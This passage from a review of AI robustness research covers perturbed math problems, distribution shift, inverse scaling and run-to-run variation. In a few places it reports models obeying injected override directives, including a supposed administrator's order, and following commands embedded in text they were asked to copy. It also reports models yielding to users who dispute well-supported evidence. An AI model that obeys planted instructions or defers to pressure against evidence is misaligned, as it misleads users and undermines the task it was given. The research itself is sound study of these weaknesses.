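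The large losses are also weaker evidence about mathematical reasoning than they seem. Models of all kinds handled changes of vocabulary fairly well. The open models failed mainly when they had to rebuild the text from single characters, which is difficult for a system that reads text in tokens of several letters. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth in rows, but 65% when it ran up and down in columns. Qwen3-30B solved 16% and about 1%. Some models also wrote very long answers without solving the problem. Nemotron 7B averaged 27,000 tokens on problems laid out around the edge of a rectangle and solved none of them. Answers that reached 32,000 tokens counted as failures, so a few more might have succeeded with a higher limit.

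This comparison cannot isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models and train them differently. In a second experiment, which gives slightly more direct evidence about size, Golikov and colleagues gave models several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem when they had solved others before it, and the commercial models were less affected. The five open models come from several developers, so the result shows that a 120-billion-parameter model can have this weakness, but not how the weakness changes with size.

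Golikov and colleagues attribute the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In the open models they could examine, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and later layers went to the earlier, irrelevant problems. That fits their explanation but does not prove that this attention caused the errors.

A small average drop in accuracy can hide large drops on individual problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), which describes the competition whose labelling rule Ishraq and colleagues used, gives examples from olympiad-level mathematics. GPT-5.2 solved one geometry problem in 100% of attempts in its original form and 60% after it was reworded. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on another problem fell from 60% to 30% when typos were added. The organisers chose these cases to show that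 their changes can mislead strong models, so the cases do not indicate how often this happens.

### Mistakes inside the reasoning

Models often continue from existing work, such as another program's calculation or their own earlier steps. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested what happens when that work is flawed. They gave 13 models GSM8K problems with the first steps of a solution and asked them to finish each one, once with correct steps and once with corrupted ones. They used 100 problems for each of five kinds of corruption.

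- **Arithmetic error:** a calculation has the wrong result, such as 42 + 14 = 54.
- **Changed unit:** a correct result appears in another unit, such as 9,600 seconds for 160 minutes.
- **Skipped steps:** the solution breaks off early and asks for the answer at once.
- **False opinion:** after a correct calculation comes a claim that the problem's author believes a different result.
- **Redundant steps:** true but useless remarks surround the correct steps.

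Robustness here is again the ratio of the two accuracies, capped at 1. Aravindan and Kejriwal fitted a straight line to this ratio against the base-10 logarithm of model size, so the slope is the gain in robustness for every tenfold increase in parameters. The table gives the slopes and how many percentage points of accuracy three Mistral models lost. A plus sign marks a gain.

| Corruption | Ministral 3B | Ministral 8B | Mistral Large (675B) | Average of 13 models | Slope |
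|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 58 | 29 | 8 | 18.0 | 0.194 |
| Changed unit | 33 | 6 | 1 | 8.6 | 0.065 |
| Skipped steps | 15 | 10 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.031 |
| False opinion | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.026 |
| Redundant steps | 6 | +3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.006 |

The slopes differ mainly because some corruptions hurt small models much more than others did. With an arithmetic error, the fitted line starts at a robustness of about 0.42 for the smallest models, which leaves a lot of room to improve. With skipped steps or a false opinion, it starts above 0.9, and redundant steps hurt hardly any model. A ratio that is already close to 1 cannot rise much, so a flat slope reflects an easy task rather than a lasting weakness in large models.

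The corruptions also differ in what a model must do to overcome them. An arithmetic error leads to a wrong answer unless the model checks a step that it has apparently been told to accept. In one problem Mark has 56 buttons and gives half away, but the corrupted step says 54. GPT-4o-mini carried on from 54 and answered 27. In a similar case Gemini 3 Flash called the wrong figure a typo, recalculated it and got the right answer. The other corruptions leave the correct information in place. A false opinion appears next to the correct equation, and redundant steps can even help. In a problem about Rachel's age, one of the redundant remarks mentions that she is 19, which is the answer.

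Scoring accounts for part of the accuracy lost when a problem's units are changed. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for answering 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes, although the two are equal. Aravindan and Kejriwal note that many of the questions do not specify a unit for the answer, so some of the loss that remains in large models may not come from reasoning errors.

The exact slopes are not very reliable because Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of the commercial models, assigning 500 billion parameters to Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2 trillion to GPT-5.2. They argue that a logarithmic scale reduces the effect of such errors. The main finding doesn't depend on these guesses, because Mistral publishes its models' sizes, and the loss from arithmetic errors fell from 58 points to 29 to 8 across its three models. But size is not the only difference between those models, since Mistral Large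 also has a newer design that uses only 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters for any one token. The problems had only three to ten steps, and a mistake deep in a longer solution may be harder to catch.

### Questions that have no answer

Golsefid's study applied seven kinds of change to the 100 school problems, at up to five levels, which gave 4,473 altered problems after automatic checks. Two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept most of their accuracy under paraphrase, noise, new formatting and extra text at every level, but had trouble with conflicting instructions and unanswerable questions.

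To create the conflicts, Golsefid left the problem intact and added directives that ranged from a mild suggestion to use another operation to a supposed administrator's order to override the task. Both of these models fell below 80% of their normal accuracy at the strongest level, and GPT-4o-mini did so at the second level. This may not all be a failure of reasoning, since a model that obeys an instruction in its prompt may be doing what it was trained to do.

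When a question was unanswerable because information was missing, all four models in the study flagged the problem in 92% to 95% of cases. They did worse on other kinds of flaw. Impossible premises, such as a farmer selling 12 of his 9 cows, were the hardest to catch. The three commercial models flagged them only 7% to 8% of the time, and in most other cases calculated an answer anyway. o4-mini, the strongest of the three on ordinary problems, did no better than GPT-4o-mini.

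The prompt asked for a final number in a fixed format, which may have encouraged the models to answer problems with impossible premises. This cannot fully explain the result, because the models still flagged missing information under the same prompt. They probably flagged a missing number because the calculation could not be completed without it, whereas an impossible premise did not prevent them from reaching an answer.

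The small phi4-mini flagged 47% of the impossible premises, far more than the others, despite being the weakest at solving ordinary problems. One small model is not enough to show that larger models are worse at this, and another language model judged the responses without a check against human judges. But the result counts against the idea that a model that can solve ordinary problems will automatically recognise impossible ones. An olympiad example from Štefánik and colleagues does too. Qwen3.5 solved one problem in every attempt, but when they changed it so that it had no solution, the model responded correctly in only 10% of attempts. Qwen3-8B showed the same drop on another problem.

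All four of Golsefid's models date from 2025 or earlier, and tests of newer ones have not settled the question. *AgentPerturb* (October 2026) compares ten frontier models as agents on pairs of normal and altered tasks. Tencent's Hunyuan-3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the normal tasks of one benchmark, but the Qwen model's score fell almost three times as much on the altered tasks. Each benchmark has only 25 tasks, so part of that gap could be chance. The models' robustness ranking also changed between benchmarks, so a model that is robust in one kind of work may not be robust in another.

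*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (September 2026), which tests eight models on scientific tasks that take many turns, also found that invalid premises reduce accuracy. On the unaltered tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was 96.4% accurate and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, was 94.8% accurate. When the task rested on an invalid premise, GPT-5.6 lost 31 points and GPT-5.5 lost 21, which left the newer model about 8 points behind. In another test, the researchers corrupted the data or the statistical evidence. All eight models lost between 34 and 53 points of accuracy, but their progress through the steps of the task fell by less than 4 points, so progress alone gave little sign of the errors.

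## Do larger models hold up better on data unlike their training data?

Larger models usually score higher on data from unfamiliar sources, but the gain is mostly what their higher accuracy on familiar data would predict. Improvements beyond that have come mainly from more varied training data. The evidence is clearest for image recognition, where researchers have studied distribution shift the longest and can control the training data.

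Much of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, such as bananas and rocking chairs. Researchers test a model on ImageNet photographs held out of training, and then on pictures of the same classes from other sources. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings, ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions, and ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects at odd angles and in unusual settings. ImageNetV2 differs least from the original, because its new photographs were collected in nearly the same way. People do about equally well on the old and new photographs, but most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the new ones.

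### The accuracy line

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image models and plotted each one's accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on shifted images. The models trained on ImageNet with no special measures fell close to a line. Their ImageNet accuracy explained nearly all of the variation in their accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet.

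The line is straight on a log-odds scale. For a model with accuracy $x$ on familiar data, it predicts an accuracy $\beta(x)$ on shifted data, where

$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a\,\log\frac{x}{1-x} + b,$$

and $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the line to the ordinary models. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above the line,

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)).$$

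Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shift halves the odds of a right answer ($a = 1$ and $b = -\log 2$). A small model gets 80% of familiar images right, which is odds of 4 to 1, so the line predicts odds of 2 to 1 on shifted images, or 67%. A larger model gets 90% right, or 9 to 1, so the line predicts 4.5 to 1, or 82%. If both models score as predicted, the larger one does 15 points better on shifted images, and its accuracy drops by 8 points instead of 13, but both have an effective robustness of zero. A third model that scores 80% on familiar images and 75% on shifted ones has an effective robustness of 8 points, because the line predicts 67% for it.

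A shrinking gap is therefore weak evidence that size itself adds robustness. But the larger model is still the best choice for labeling shifted images, since it gets more of them right than either of the others.

In practice, changing a model's size mostly moves it along the line that relates accuracy on data like its training data to accuracy on different data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on small pictures of ten kinds of object and varied model size, training time and the number of training images. All three affected accuracy, but the models stayed on the same line. Miller and colleagues found similar lines for satellite images from later years and for photos from wildlife cameras in new places.

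The line is only an observed pattern, and it has exceptions. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for tumours in tissue slides, and those with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy training data and irrelevant features can even reverse the pattern, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on shifted data.

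Few of the models that Taori and colleagues tested were above the line. Training against artificial noise or deliberate attacks usually gave little or no benefit on natural shifts. Much larger training sets helped only sometimes. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above the line, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was 0.2 points below it.

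### How CLIP rose above the line

OpenAI's CLIP was the first model to rise far above the line. OpenAI trained it to match pictures with text, using 400 million captioned images. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana", so it can classify ImageNet pictures without any training on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted images. When the researchers then used ImageNet to train a classifier on top of CLIP, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on shifted images fell slightly, and most of its effective robustness disappeared.

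CLIP's developers had found that the network's size and design did not affect its robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five other possible causes: the number of training images, where they came from, the captions, the phrases used in testing, and the training objective.

To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than CLIP. Another experiment used 15 million captioned Flickr images, a collection that does make CLIP-style models robust. They trained a model on the images alone, then taught it the classes by searching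 the captions for class names, which gave usable labels for about a ninth of the images. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions, and its effective robustness was similar. Changing the test phrases or the training objective also brought no real gain in robustness.

In earlier experiments, training on a random part of a dataset had lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of images as the reason for CLIP's robustness. That left the source of the images, and they concluded that CLIP was robust because its training images were more diverse. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports this conclusion. CLIP models trained on any of six broad collections were robust, while those trained on captioned ImageNet images were not.

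More images of the same kind therefore do not seem to add effective robustness. But quantity and variety are hard to separate in practice, because a developer who wants hundreds of millions of images has to take them from many sources.

### Had CLIP already seen similar images?

Close matches between training and test images explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) started with 200 million web images and removed the 8.3 million most like those drawings, leaving a set no closer to them than ImageNet's own training images are. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images scored 45% on the drawings, down from 50% but well above the 14% or so that the accuracy line predicted.

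Many other drawings were still in the training set, though, and a drawing of a cat might help a model recognise a drawing of a dog. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions, and used it to select 57 million web photographs. CLIP trained on these averaged 22% accuracy on renditions, compared with 41% when trained on 57 million random web images. On natural photographs, the two models scored nearly the same, at 37% and 38%. The relative drop in accuracy on renditions was about the same for every training set from 4 to 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would close the gap.

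CLIP's success with drawings came largely from drawings in its training data. The model trained only on photographs was as far above the line on ObjectNet and similar sets as models trained on the full mixture, so CLIP's robustness to unusual photographs did not depend on drawings. The variety of its training data may explain this robustness too, since web photographs probably show objects from more angles and in more settings than ImageNet does, but the experiment did not test that.

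CLIP did badly on images unlike almost anything in its training data. That data contained hardly any images like the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test, and CLIP classified only 88% of the digits correctly. A simple statistical model applied to the raw pixels does better.

### More parameters, and shape versus texture

The effect of parameter count is easiest to see in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), which compares Google's ViT-22B, an image model with 22 billion parameters, with ViT-e, which has 4 billion and was trained on the same data. The larger model scored only 0.25 points higher on ImageNet, but 2.8 points higher on ObjectNet and 2.2 points higher on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older model had misclassified. It scored no higher on ImageNet-R.

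The gain on ImageNet-A roughly fits the earlier trend. Taori and colleagues had found that, among accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The gain on ObjectNet looks more like a real exception. But ImageNet scores were already near 90%, and if some of the remaining errors come from wrong or ambiguous labels, a better model can hardly improve on ImageNet even when it improves on other tests.

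ViT-22B also differed from most earlier models in what it used to recognise objects. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When they gave a cat the skin of an elephant, a standard network called it an elephant, whereas people tend to go by shape. The usual score is

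$$\text{shape reliance} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}},$$

where the two counts are the answers that match the shape and those that match the texture. Most image models score 20% to 30% and people score 96%. ViT-22B reached 87%, the highest score for any image model at the time. This could matter for distribution shift, because a drawing keeps an object's shape but loses most of its texture.

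Size may not have been the cause, because ViT-22B was also trained on about 4 billion images, far more than most of the models with lower scores. Models can also learn to rely on shape from small training sets. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) showed this with collections of 0.28 to 1.5 million images, by imitating the development of human sight.

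Later work has also questioned the score. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. Many of the combined pictures are also hard to recognise. When standard networks could choose from all their classes, they identified the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead removed shape, texture or colour from images and measured the effect. They found that older networks rely mainly on local details of shape, and that modern training methods and designs reduce this reliance. ViT-22B clearly behaved more like people on the combined pictures, but that is limited evidence about how it processes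 images in general.

### Current vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images usually join a vision network to a language model, and enlarging the language model has not reliably made them more robust. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found that most of these models rely on shape more than texture, with shape scores of 53% to 74% when answering questions. These scores did not consistently rise or fall with the size of the language model. Compared with its vision network alone, LLaVA-NeXT scored 0.2 points lower at 7B and 3.9 lower at 34B, while the older LLaVA 1.5 scored 1.5 points higher at 7B and 4.2 higher at 13B. Changing the prompt had a larger effect, moving one model's score between 49% and 72%.

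*The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025) compares Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models of different sizes. Moderate increases in size greatly improved scores on familiar kinds of image, but Qwen's largest model, with 72 billion parameters, did much worse. The gains did not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of image. The researchers suggest that developers need to scale the vision and language parts together.

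*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports a similar split for small, deliberate changes to the input. On MMMU, a test of image-based questions from many academic subjects, accuracy rose with size across Qwen3-VL models from 2 to 32 billion parameters, but all the larger models were less robust than the smallest. On another benchmark, the changes generally flipped more of the larger models' answers, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so some of this instability cancels out in the average score. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found some types of question on which larger vision-language models do worse than smaller ones from the same family.

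*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that the large commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also often failed when an image was shifted by a few pixels or a question was reworded without changing its meaning. Both models are now old, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is in their successors.

### Language models

Kaplan and colleagues found that as a language model's loss on its training distribution falls, its loss on unfamiliar text falls too, which is roughly parallel to the accuracy line. Testing whether a language model rises above such a line is harder, because its training text covers so much that few tests are certain to be unfamiliar.

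A gain on one unfamiliar dataset may not carry over to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo2 and OPT language models further on a task and tested them repeatedly on several datasets that differed from the training data. After controlling for accuracy on the original task, they found that performance on some pairs of datasets improved together, while on other pairs a gain on one accompanied a loss on the other. The pattern depended on the model.

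Larger language models may be better at applying later training to new material. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) reports that, after training on school mathematics, larger models generalised better to other, mostly harder problems, with a 14B model gaining up to 6.2% on one of the tests. The larger models may have learned more from the training overall, in which case they would also have improved more on familiar problems. Training in one language carried over only partly to others. A 1.5B model trained in Bengali improved by 16.8 points in Bengali and 4.0 in languages it had not trained on.

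As with images, varied training data can determine whether a model holds up on unfamiliar data. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) used prompts that follow abstract rules, with tokens filling different roles. In the most biased training data, a token's identity revealed its role, so a model could succeed by memorising the pairings without learning the rule. Models trained on this data with only 100 different tokens failed when the pairings were reversed, while models trained with a larger vocabulary passed the same test however biased their training data had been. Memorising the pairings presumably became harder as the number of tokens grew, which made the rule easier to learn by comparison.

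## When does a larger model do worse than a smaller one?

A larger model is most likely to do worse when the right answer conflicts with a very common pattern in its training text. Researchers call a drop in task performance as models grow "inverse scaling". The best-known examples come from tasks that people designed to produce it. It is uncommon on ordinary benchmarks, and it sometimes reverses at larger sizes.

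### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants submitted at least 300 questions, along with results from several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that no task could win a prize because of a quirk of GPT-3 alone. They also paid people to answer a sample from each winning task, because if wrong answers were marked as right, larger models would score worse simply by answering correctly more often. People agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

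Eleven of the 99 entries won the lowest prize, worth $5,000. None won a larger prize, mainly because the entries did not demonstrate serious consequences outside the test.

One winning task, Memo Trap, asks for a quote that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to prefer the usual ending, "fonder". Another winning task, NeQA, inserts "not" into multiple-choice questions. One question asks which of two things a beagle is not, a dog or a pigeon. Small models guessed, but many larger models chose answers like "dog" and scored below chance.

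McKenzie and colleagues attribute the Memo Trap errors to memorised text that overrides the instructions. For NeQA they blame an easier "distractor" task, because a model can learn that beagles are dogs before it can handle the negation. They propose two more causes:

- **Imitation of flawed text.** If John has a pet, he has a dog, and he has no dog. Larger models often denied that he therefore has no pet, a mistake that people also make.
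- **Misleading examples.** One prompt gives ten examples of bets, in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. It then asks about a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, which happened to win. Many larger models approved of it.

These explanations fit the errors, but the contest did not test them separately. The evidence for imitation is especially weak. The correct answer to every question in the logic task is "yes", so most models scored near 100% or near 0%. A model that leaned towards "no" on questions of this form would seem to have lost the ability to reason logically.

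### Trends that turn upward again

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which has 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. Accuracy rose steadily with model size on one task, and on the other six it was U-shaped, falling and then rising again.

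Distractor tasks could explain the U shape. On a question with two options, a small model that can neither recognise beagles as dogs nor handle the "not" guesses and scores about 50%. A medium-sized model that recognises beagles as dogs but misses the "not" tends to pick the wrong answer, so it scores below 50%. A still larger model handles both and scores well. If so, inverse scaling reverses once models are large enough, though Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative.

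When accuracy falls and then rises with scale, it does not always recover fully. On several tasks, PaLM's largest model still scored close to or below its smallest. Prompting helped more. Adding one solved example made the four remaining downward trends U-shaped or flat. When the example included written-out reasoning, accuracy rose steadily with size on four tasks, although on one of them this was because the small models got worse.

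GPT-4 also had mixed results. It did well on the logic task and the bets but scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. Improvement with scale can also reverse. In one task, models had to copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Performance improved up to a training compute of about $10^{21}$ operations and then fell, apparently because the models had become better at following commands. A trend among small models, whether improving or worsening, is therefore a poor guide to how larger ones will perform.

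### Two swapped function names

A programming example shows how better prediction can produce worse answers. In the language Python, `len` returns the length of something and `print` displays it on the screen. A program can exchange the two names:

```python
len, print = print, len

def show_length(x):
    """Print the length of x."""
```

The usual way to finish this function is `print(len(x))`. After the names `len` and `print` are swapped, the correct line is `len(print(x))`, although it looks odd.

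Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, took 1,000 real functions from public code and put a swap like this before each one. They then compared the probability $P$ that a model gave to the original code, which was now wrong, with the probability it gave to the corrected code. The loss for each function was

$$-\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+P(\text{usual})}.$$

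If a model assigns the usual code 9 times the probability of the correct code, its loss is 2.3, and the loss rises to 4.6 when the ratio is 99.

Every model in this test preferred the wrong code every time, so accuracy was zero at all sizes and could not fall with size. Larger models in Meta's OPT family and OpenAI's GPT-3 family were more confident in the same error. Salesforce's CodeGen models, which had trained heavily on code, changed little with size. Each family had only a few sizes, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

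This probably happens because the models are trained to predict text. In ordinary code, a function that prints a length nearly always contains `print(len(x))`. A larger model learns this pattern more precisely than a small one and gives less probability to unusual endings, which lowers its loss on ordinary code. The swap in the first line should reverse its preference, but such lines are so rare that ignoring them barely raises the training loss. Until the model learns to use that line, each improvement on ordinary code makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

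This complicates Pachocki's argument that intelligence comes from learning to predict. A perfect predictor would account for the swap, because working programs that contain a swap use the new names afterward. But a model can become much better at predicting typical text long before it learns the rare exceptions.

Chat models from 2023 also did poorly. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed them both versions and asked which was correct, GPT-4 was right less than 4% of the time and Anthropic's Claude models were right 10% to 18%. The larger Claude model did better than the smaller one.

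In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) found a related failure when they gave well-known physical constants and units new values and asked models to use them. Larger models did worse and were more confident in their wrong answers. Changing the prompt or the answer format affected the results but did not stop models from reverting to the memorised values.

Newer programming tests make it easier to identify the cause. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gives models explicit rules for a programming language, then either swaps the meanings of familiar operators or replaces the operators with characters from an ancient Caucasian script, which have no usual meaning in code. A model that can follow the rules with the unfamiliar characters but not with the swapped operators is probably relying on the operators' usual meanings. *Predicting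 Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses the same two changes to test whether models can trace what a program does.

The 2025 paper found that the problem persisted in models newer than those of 2023. It doesn't establish how often the strongest current models make this mistake, or whether larger models still make it more often. A model that can run its code has another way to catch the error. After the swap, `print(len(x))` crashes in Python because it tries to take the length of `None`.

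### Users who dispute the evidence

A user who insists on a wrong answer can also pull a model away from the right one. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 770 claims from official US climate reports. The reports' authors had rated their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low, and 19 models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters had to give the same rating. In some prompts the user pressed for a rating near the opposite end of the scale, for example by saying that several researchers considered the evidence weak.

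When the prompt contained only a claim and an appeal to authority, Gemma 3 scored 54% at 270 million parameters, 0% at 1 billion and 4 billion, and 27% at 12 billion. Koneru and colleagues conclude that robustness does not rise steadily with size and that some small to mid-sized models are especially easy to sway.

The smallest model's success is doubtful, though, because it scored exactly 54.2% both with and without pressure, and 53.9% of the claims are rated "high". A model that answered "high" almost every time, whatever the prompt contained, would get nearly the same score. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy rose with size, from 0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 7% at 7 billion and 36% at 32 billion. If the smallest Gemma model is left out, these figures suggest that larger models resist pressure better, although Koneru and colleagues also found uneven trends when they supplied all the evidence.

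Differences between model families are easier to see. The table gives accuracy (%) under the same appeal to authority when Koneru and colleagues added increasing amounts of text from the reports.

| Model | Claim only | Evidence added | Research gaps added | Confidence statement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.3 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 49.6 |
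| Gemma 3 12B | 26.9 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 47.3 |

Evidence helped the Mistral and Qwen models but made the other two easier to sway, especially when it included a list of open questions, which may have made the user's doubts seem more reasonable. The last column is the most worrying because the prompts included the confidence statement, which explains the official rating in the reports' standard terms. Even Qwen2.5 32B then gave the right rating only 66.5% of the time.

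### Longer reasoning

More inference compute can also lower accuracy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models did worse when they reasoned for longer. In one set-up, they told the model how much to reason. In the other, they left the length to the model, collected five answers to each question and compared those with shorter and longer reasoning.

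In the simplest task, a model reads about two fruits, such as an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability, and must say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right without extended reasoning, but with long reasoning it answered only 85% to 90% correctly. When the irrelevant material was Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the probability version, perhaps partly because it reasoned more briefly.

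DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped the most: with five distracting statements, it fell from about 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. This result is weaker evidence that length causes errors, because a model may write more on questions it was already likely to get wrong. When Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1's accuracy did not drop in this way. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both set-ups, which makes a causal effect more likely.

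Another task is to predict a student's grade from facts about the student's life. Hours of study predict the grade best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict grades poorly. Showing the model 8 or 16 other students with their grades largely corrected this. Models also did worse in their longer answers to logic puzzles, where they tended to test too many possibilities and doubt sound deductions. When Gema and colleagues set the length of these answers, the results were mixed.

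Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, and it did little harm on the tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. So longer reasoning does not necessarily hurt performance on tasks where larger models do worse. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tasks are artificial.

Later papers support the basic finding but disagree about how far it applies. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy first rises with the length of reasoning, then falls as the output becomes repetitive. In some cases, a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it as it keeps reasoning. Shorter answers were more accurate on average, but this average can mislead because easy questions need less reasoning.

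*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for using older reasoning models and overlooking differences between them. It argues that a model's training after pretraining determines how long it can reason coherently, so some models benefit from long reasoning on hard problems while others do best with short reasoning.

### How common is inverse scaling?

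The prize and the longer-reasoning study used tasks chosen to show the effect, so they can't be used to estimate how often larger models do worse. Ordinary benchmarks are better for this. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) compared 31 language models on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. Small models did better on 7.7% of the problems and large models on 48.1%. Some of that 7.7% is probably luck, because Hakim identified those problems from the same results that showed the small models' advantage.

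Long answers may explain part of the rest. Hakim gave seven models problems on which small models had done better, and limited answers to 50 words in mathematics and 10 in reading. The large models' accuracy rose from 40% to 67% while the small models' fell by 3 points, and in mathematics the large models overtook the small ones. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the large models had failed on these problems before, and almost any new prompt would lead them to solve some. Hakim also chose the large models partly because they tended to over-elaborate.

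Saxena and colleagues compared larger and smaller vision-language models from the same family on standard benchmarks, one type of question at a time. The larger model did better in 74.8% of 10,434 comparisons. The smaller one led by at least five questions in 375, or 3.6%. Only 133 of those leads were statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons, so chance accounts for some of the 375.

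Other cases are harder to dismiss. On questions that require combining several views of a scene, smaller models beat larger ones in all four families. On a jigsaw task, Qwen3-VL scored 84% at 4 billion parameters and 60% at 30 billion, although the larger model uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time. When Saxena and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, the smaller model kept its lead in about a quarter of the 375 cases where it had been ahead. The models in a family can also differ in training data and vision network, so size may not be the cause.

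Most of these reversals were local dips. Accuracy both rose and fell as model size increased in 87% of the affected cases. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest models in three of the families, the smallest led by five or more questions in 9 of 666 comparisons.

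## Do larger models give the same result each time?

Larger models are not reliably more stable than smaller ones. The most accurate agents repeat their results more often, but partly because they usually succeed. On hard questions, a larger model makes fewer errors, but the share of its error that comes from giving different answers each time may stay the same or grow. Most of the evidence comes from two research projects published in 2026, which measure stability in different ways.

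### Why repeated runs differ

Runs differ partly because the program draws each next token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two candidates have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely token.

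Output often varies between runs even at temperature zero, which should make it repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues list several reasons. One is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A computer that kept only three digits would get 100 if it added 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, because it would round 100.4 down twice. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of each group, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions.

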